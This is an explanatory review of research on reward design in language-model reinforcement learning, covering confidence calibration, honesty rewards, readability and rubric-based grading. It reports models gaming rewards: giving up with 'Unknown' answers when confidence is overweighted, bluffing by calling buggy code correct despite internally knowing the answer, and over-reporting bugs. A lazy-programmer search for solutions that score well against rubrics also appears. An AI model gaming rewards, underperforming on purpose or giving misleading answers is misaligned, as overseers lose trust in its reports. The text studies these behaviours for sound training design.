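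In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of rewards on three small models and found that rewarding correctness alone generally produced the most overconfidence. The amount of overconfidence depends on how often the model is right. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), a model trained only for correctness showed no overconfidence on a test where it answered 93 percent of questions correctly, but a great deal on one where it answered 5 percent correctly. A developer who checked confidence only on easy questions would miss the overconfidence on hard ones.

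### Paying too much for honesty

Damani and colleagues' reward works because the model never gains by being wrong on purpose. If the model has a chance p of being right and reports p as its confidence, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². That is positive whenever p is above zero, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence gets a reward of zero.

Doubling the weight on confidence changes the expected reward to p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half.

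| Chance of being right | Honest attempt, weight 1 | Honest attempt, weight 2 | Deliberately wrong, zero confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | 0 |

With the double weight, a model gains by giving up on any question it would probably get wrong. Tan and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, did so on questions like those in the earlier experiment:

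| Reward | Accuracy, easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and confidence, weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and confidence, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Confidence only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under such rewards, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. The double weight reduced accuracy by more than half on hard questions but by only a sixth on easy ones, as the formula would suggest. The effect varied widely between subjects. On one set of maths problems the double weight did almost no harm, and on another it reduced accuracy to practically zero. Tan and colleagues proved that certain schemes give the model no reason to answer wrongly, yet one of these still cut accuracy on the easier problems in the second maths set from 53 to 33 percent.

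*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a model that has to decide whether a Python program is correct. The model can report a bug and supply an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm. It can also answer that the program is correct, which no number of tests can prove. The experiment deliberately gave a reward of b for every answer of "correct", without checking it, and a reward of r for a bug report whose input made the program fail. The model could therefore cheat by calling a buggy program correct, since that answer always received b.

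If the model finds a working input with probability p, an honest attempt on a buggy program receives an average reward of p × r. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that the model would stay honest if p × r was greater than b, and would otherwise learn to bluff. Their two coding models succeeded a little over 70 percent of the time before training, so the reward for an honest bug report, r, had to be about 1.4 times the reward for the unchecked answer, b.

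They tested the rule in seven settings, including logic puzzles and school maths, and no model with p × r above b ended up mostly bluffing. Some models slightly below that threshold also stayed honest, because practice raised their success rate before bluffing took over. To check this explanation, the researchers ran a control on the logic puzzles in which honest attempts earned r at random. The average reward was the same at the start but did not rise as the model improved. Every control run below the threshold ended in bluffing.

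In one set of logic puzzles, researchers fitted a simple statistical reader to the model's internal activity before training. The reader could still extract the right answer after the model had started to give misleading ones, so the reward had changed the model's answers much more than the information it had.

Too large a reward for honest bug reports can lead a model to report bugs in correct programs. When p × r was twice b, both coding models recognised correct programs about as often as before training. When it was three times b, they recognised only 45 and 52 percent of them and reported bugs in the rest. The reward for "I don't know" has to be limited for the same reason. If the reward for a right answer is 1, a model that solves 70 percent of its maths problems should receive less than 0.7 for abstaining, or it will tend to stop trying.

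Bottman and Oblomkov also found that the reward for honest answers need not stay high. On harder logic puzzles, they first trained a model with a high reward, then cut the reward to slightly below the line. The model stayed at least 67 percent honest in three runs. The same model trained with the lower reward from the start was at most 47 percent honest.

Wang and Huang's model predicts that rewarding one neglected quality will draw effort away from those that remain unrewarded. In these experiments, the damage was mainly to abilities the reward already covered, such as solving problems and recognising correct programs. Some unrewarded behaviour improved. Shi and colleagues' models learned to refuse factual questions, and Damani and colleagues' model became better calibrated on subjects outside its training. This is only a partial test of the prediction, because the results concern accuracy,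 refusals and confidence, and a model's explanations could have become harder to follow even as it became more honest.

### Rewarding readability

Training on verifiable rewards can make a model's written reasoning harder to follow. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model it had trained with automatic checks on its answers and their format. The model became much better at maths, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, the main model it released at the same time, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The added reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. The share of words in the intended language is only a proxy for readability, though, because a reader can still get lost in reasoning that is entirely in English.

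Code quality requires longer lists of criteria, called rubrics. FrontierCode uses rubrics to grade finished models, but its methods show how much work a good one takes. Some criteria become automatic checks. For example, the grader checks whether a model's tests are useful by running them on the original faulty program, where they should fail. Other checks limit which files the model may change. A second language model judges the code's readability and design against written instructions.

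The maintainers then try to break their own rubrics. They act as a lazy programmer might, looking for a bad solution that scores well. They also write an unusual but valid solution to see whether the rubric wrongly rejects it. Cognition also asks Devin to find ways around the criteria. These checks matter even more if the rubric is used as a reward, because the model would try far more solutions during training than any maintainer would, and training would reinforce whatever scored well.

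Lu and colleagues report that each task took its author more than 40 hours, so the 150 tasks in the first version took over 6,000 hours. Shi and colleagues trained on about 40,000 problems, and preparing that many with the same care would take over 1.6 million hours, or about 800 years of full-time work. A developer could use fewer tasks or have a model write the rubrics, but those rubrics would be only as good as the model's judgment of what maintainers want.

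Limiting how far training may move the model takes much less work, since nobody has to describe the quality in question, but it can preserve only what the original model already had. Damani and colleagues used no such limit. A strict one might have kept their model from reporting full confidence in every answer, but it would have preserved most of the overconfidence, because the base model's stated confidence was already about 93 percent while it got 40 percent of the answers right. Similarly, a limit could at best have kept Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refusing 30 percent of unanswerable problems, far below the 85 percent it reached once refusals earned a reward. Limits seem better suited to habits the original model has already learned well, such as commenting its code.
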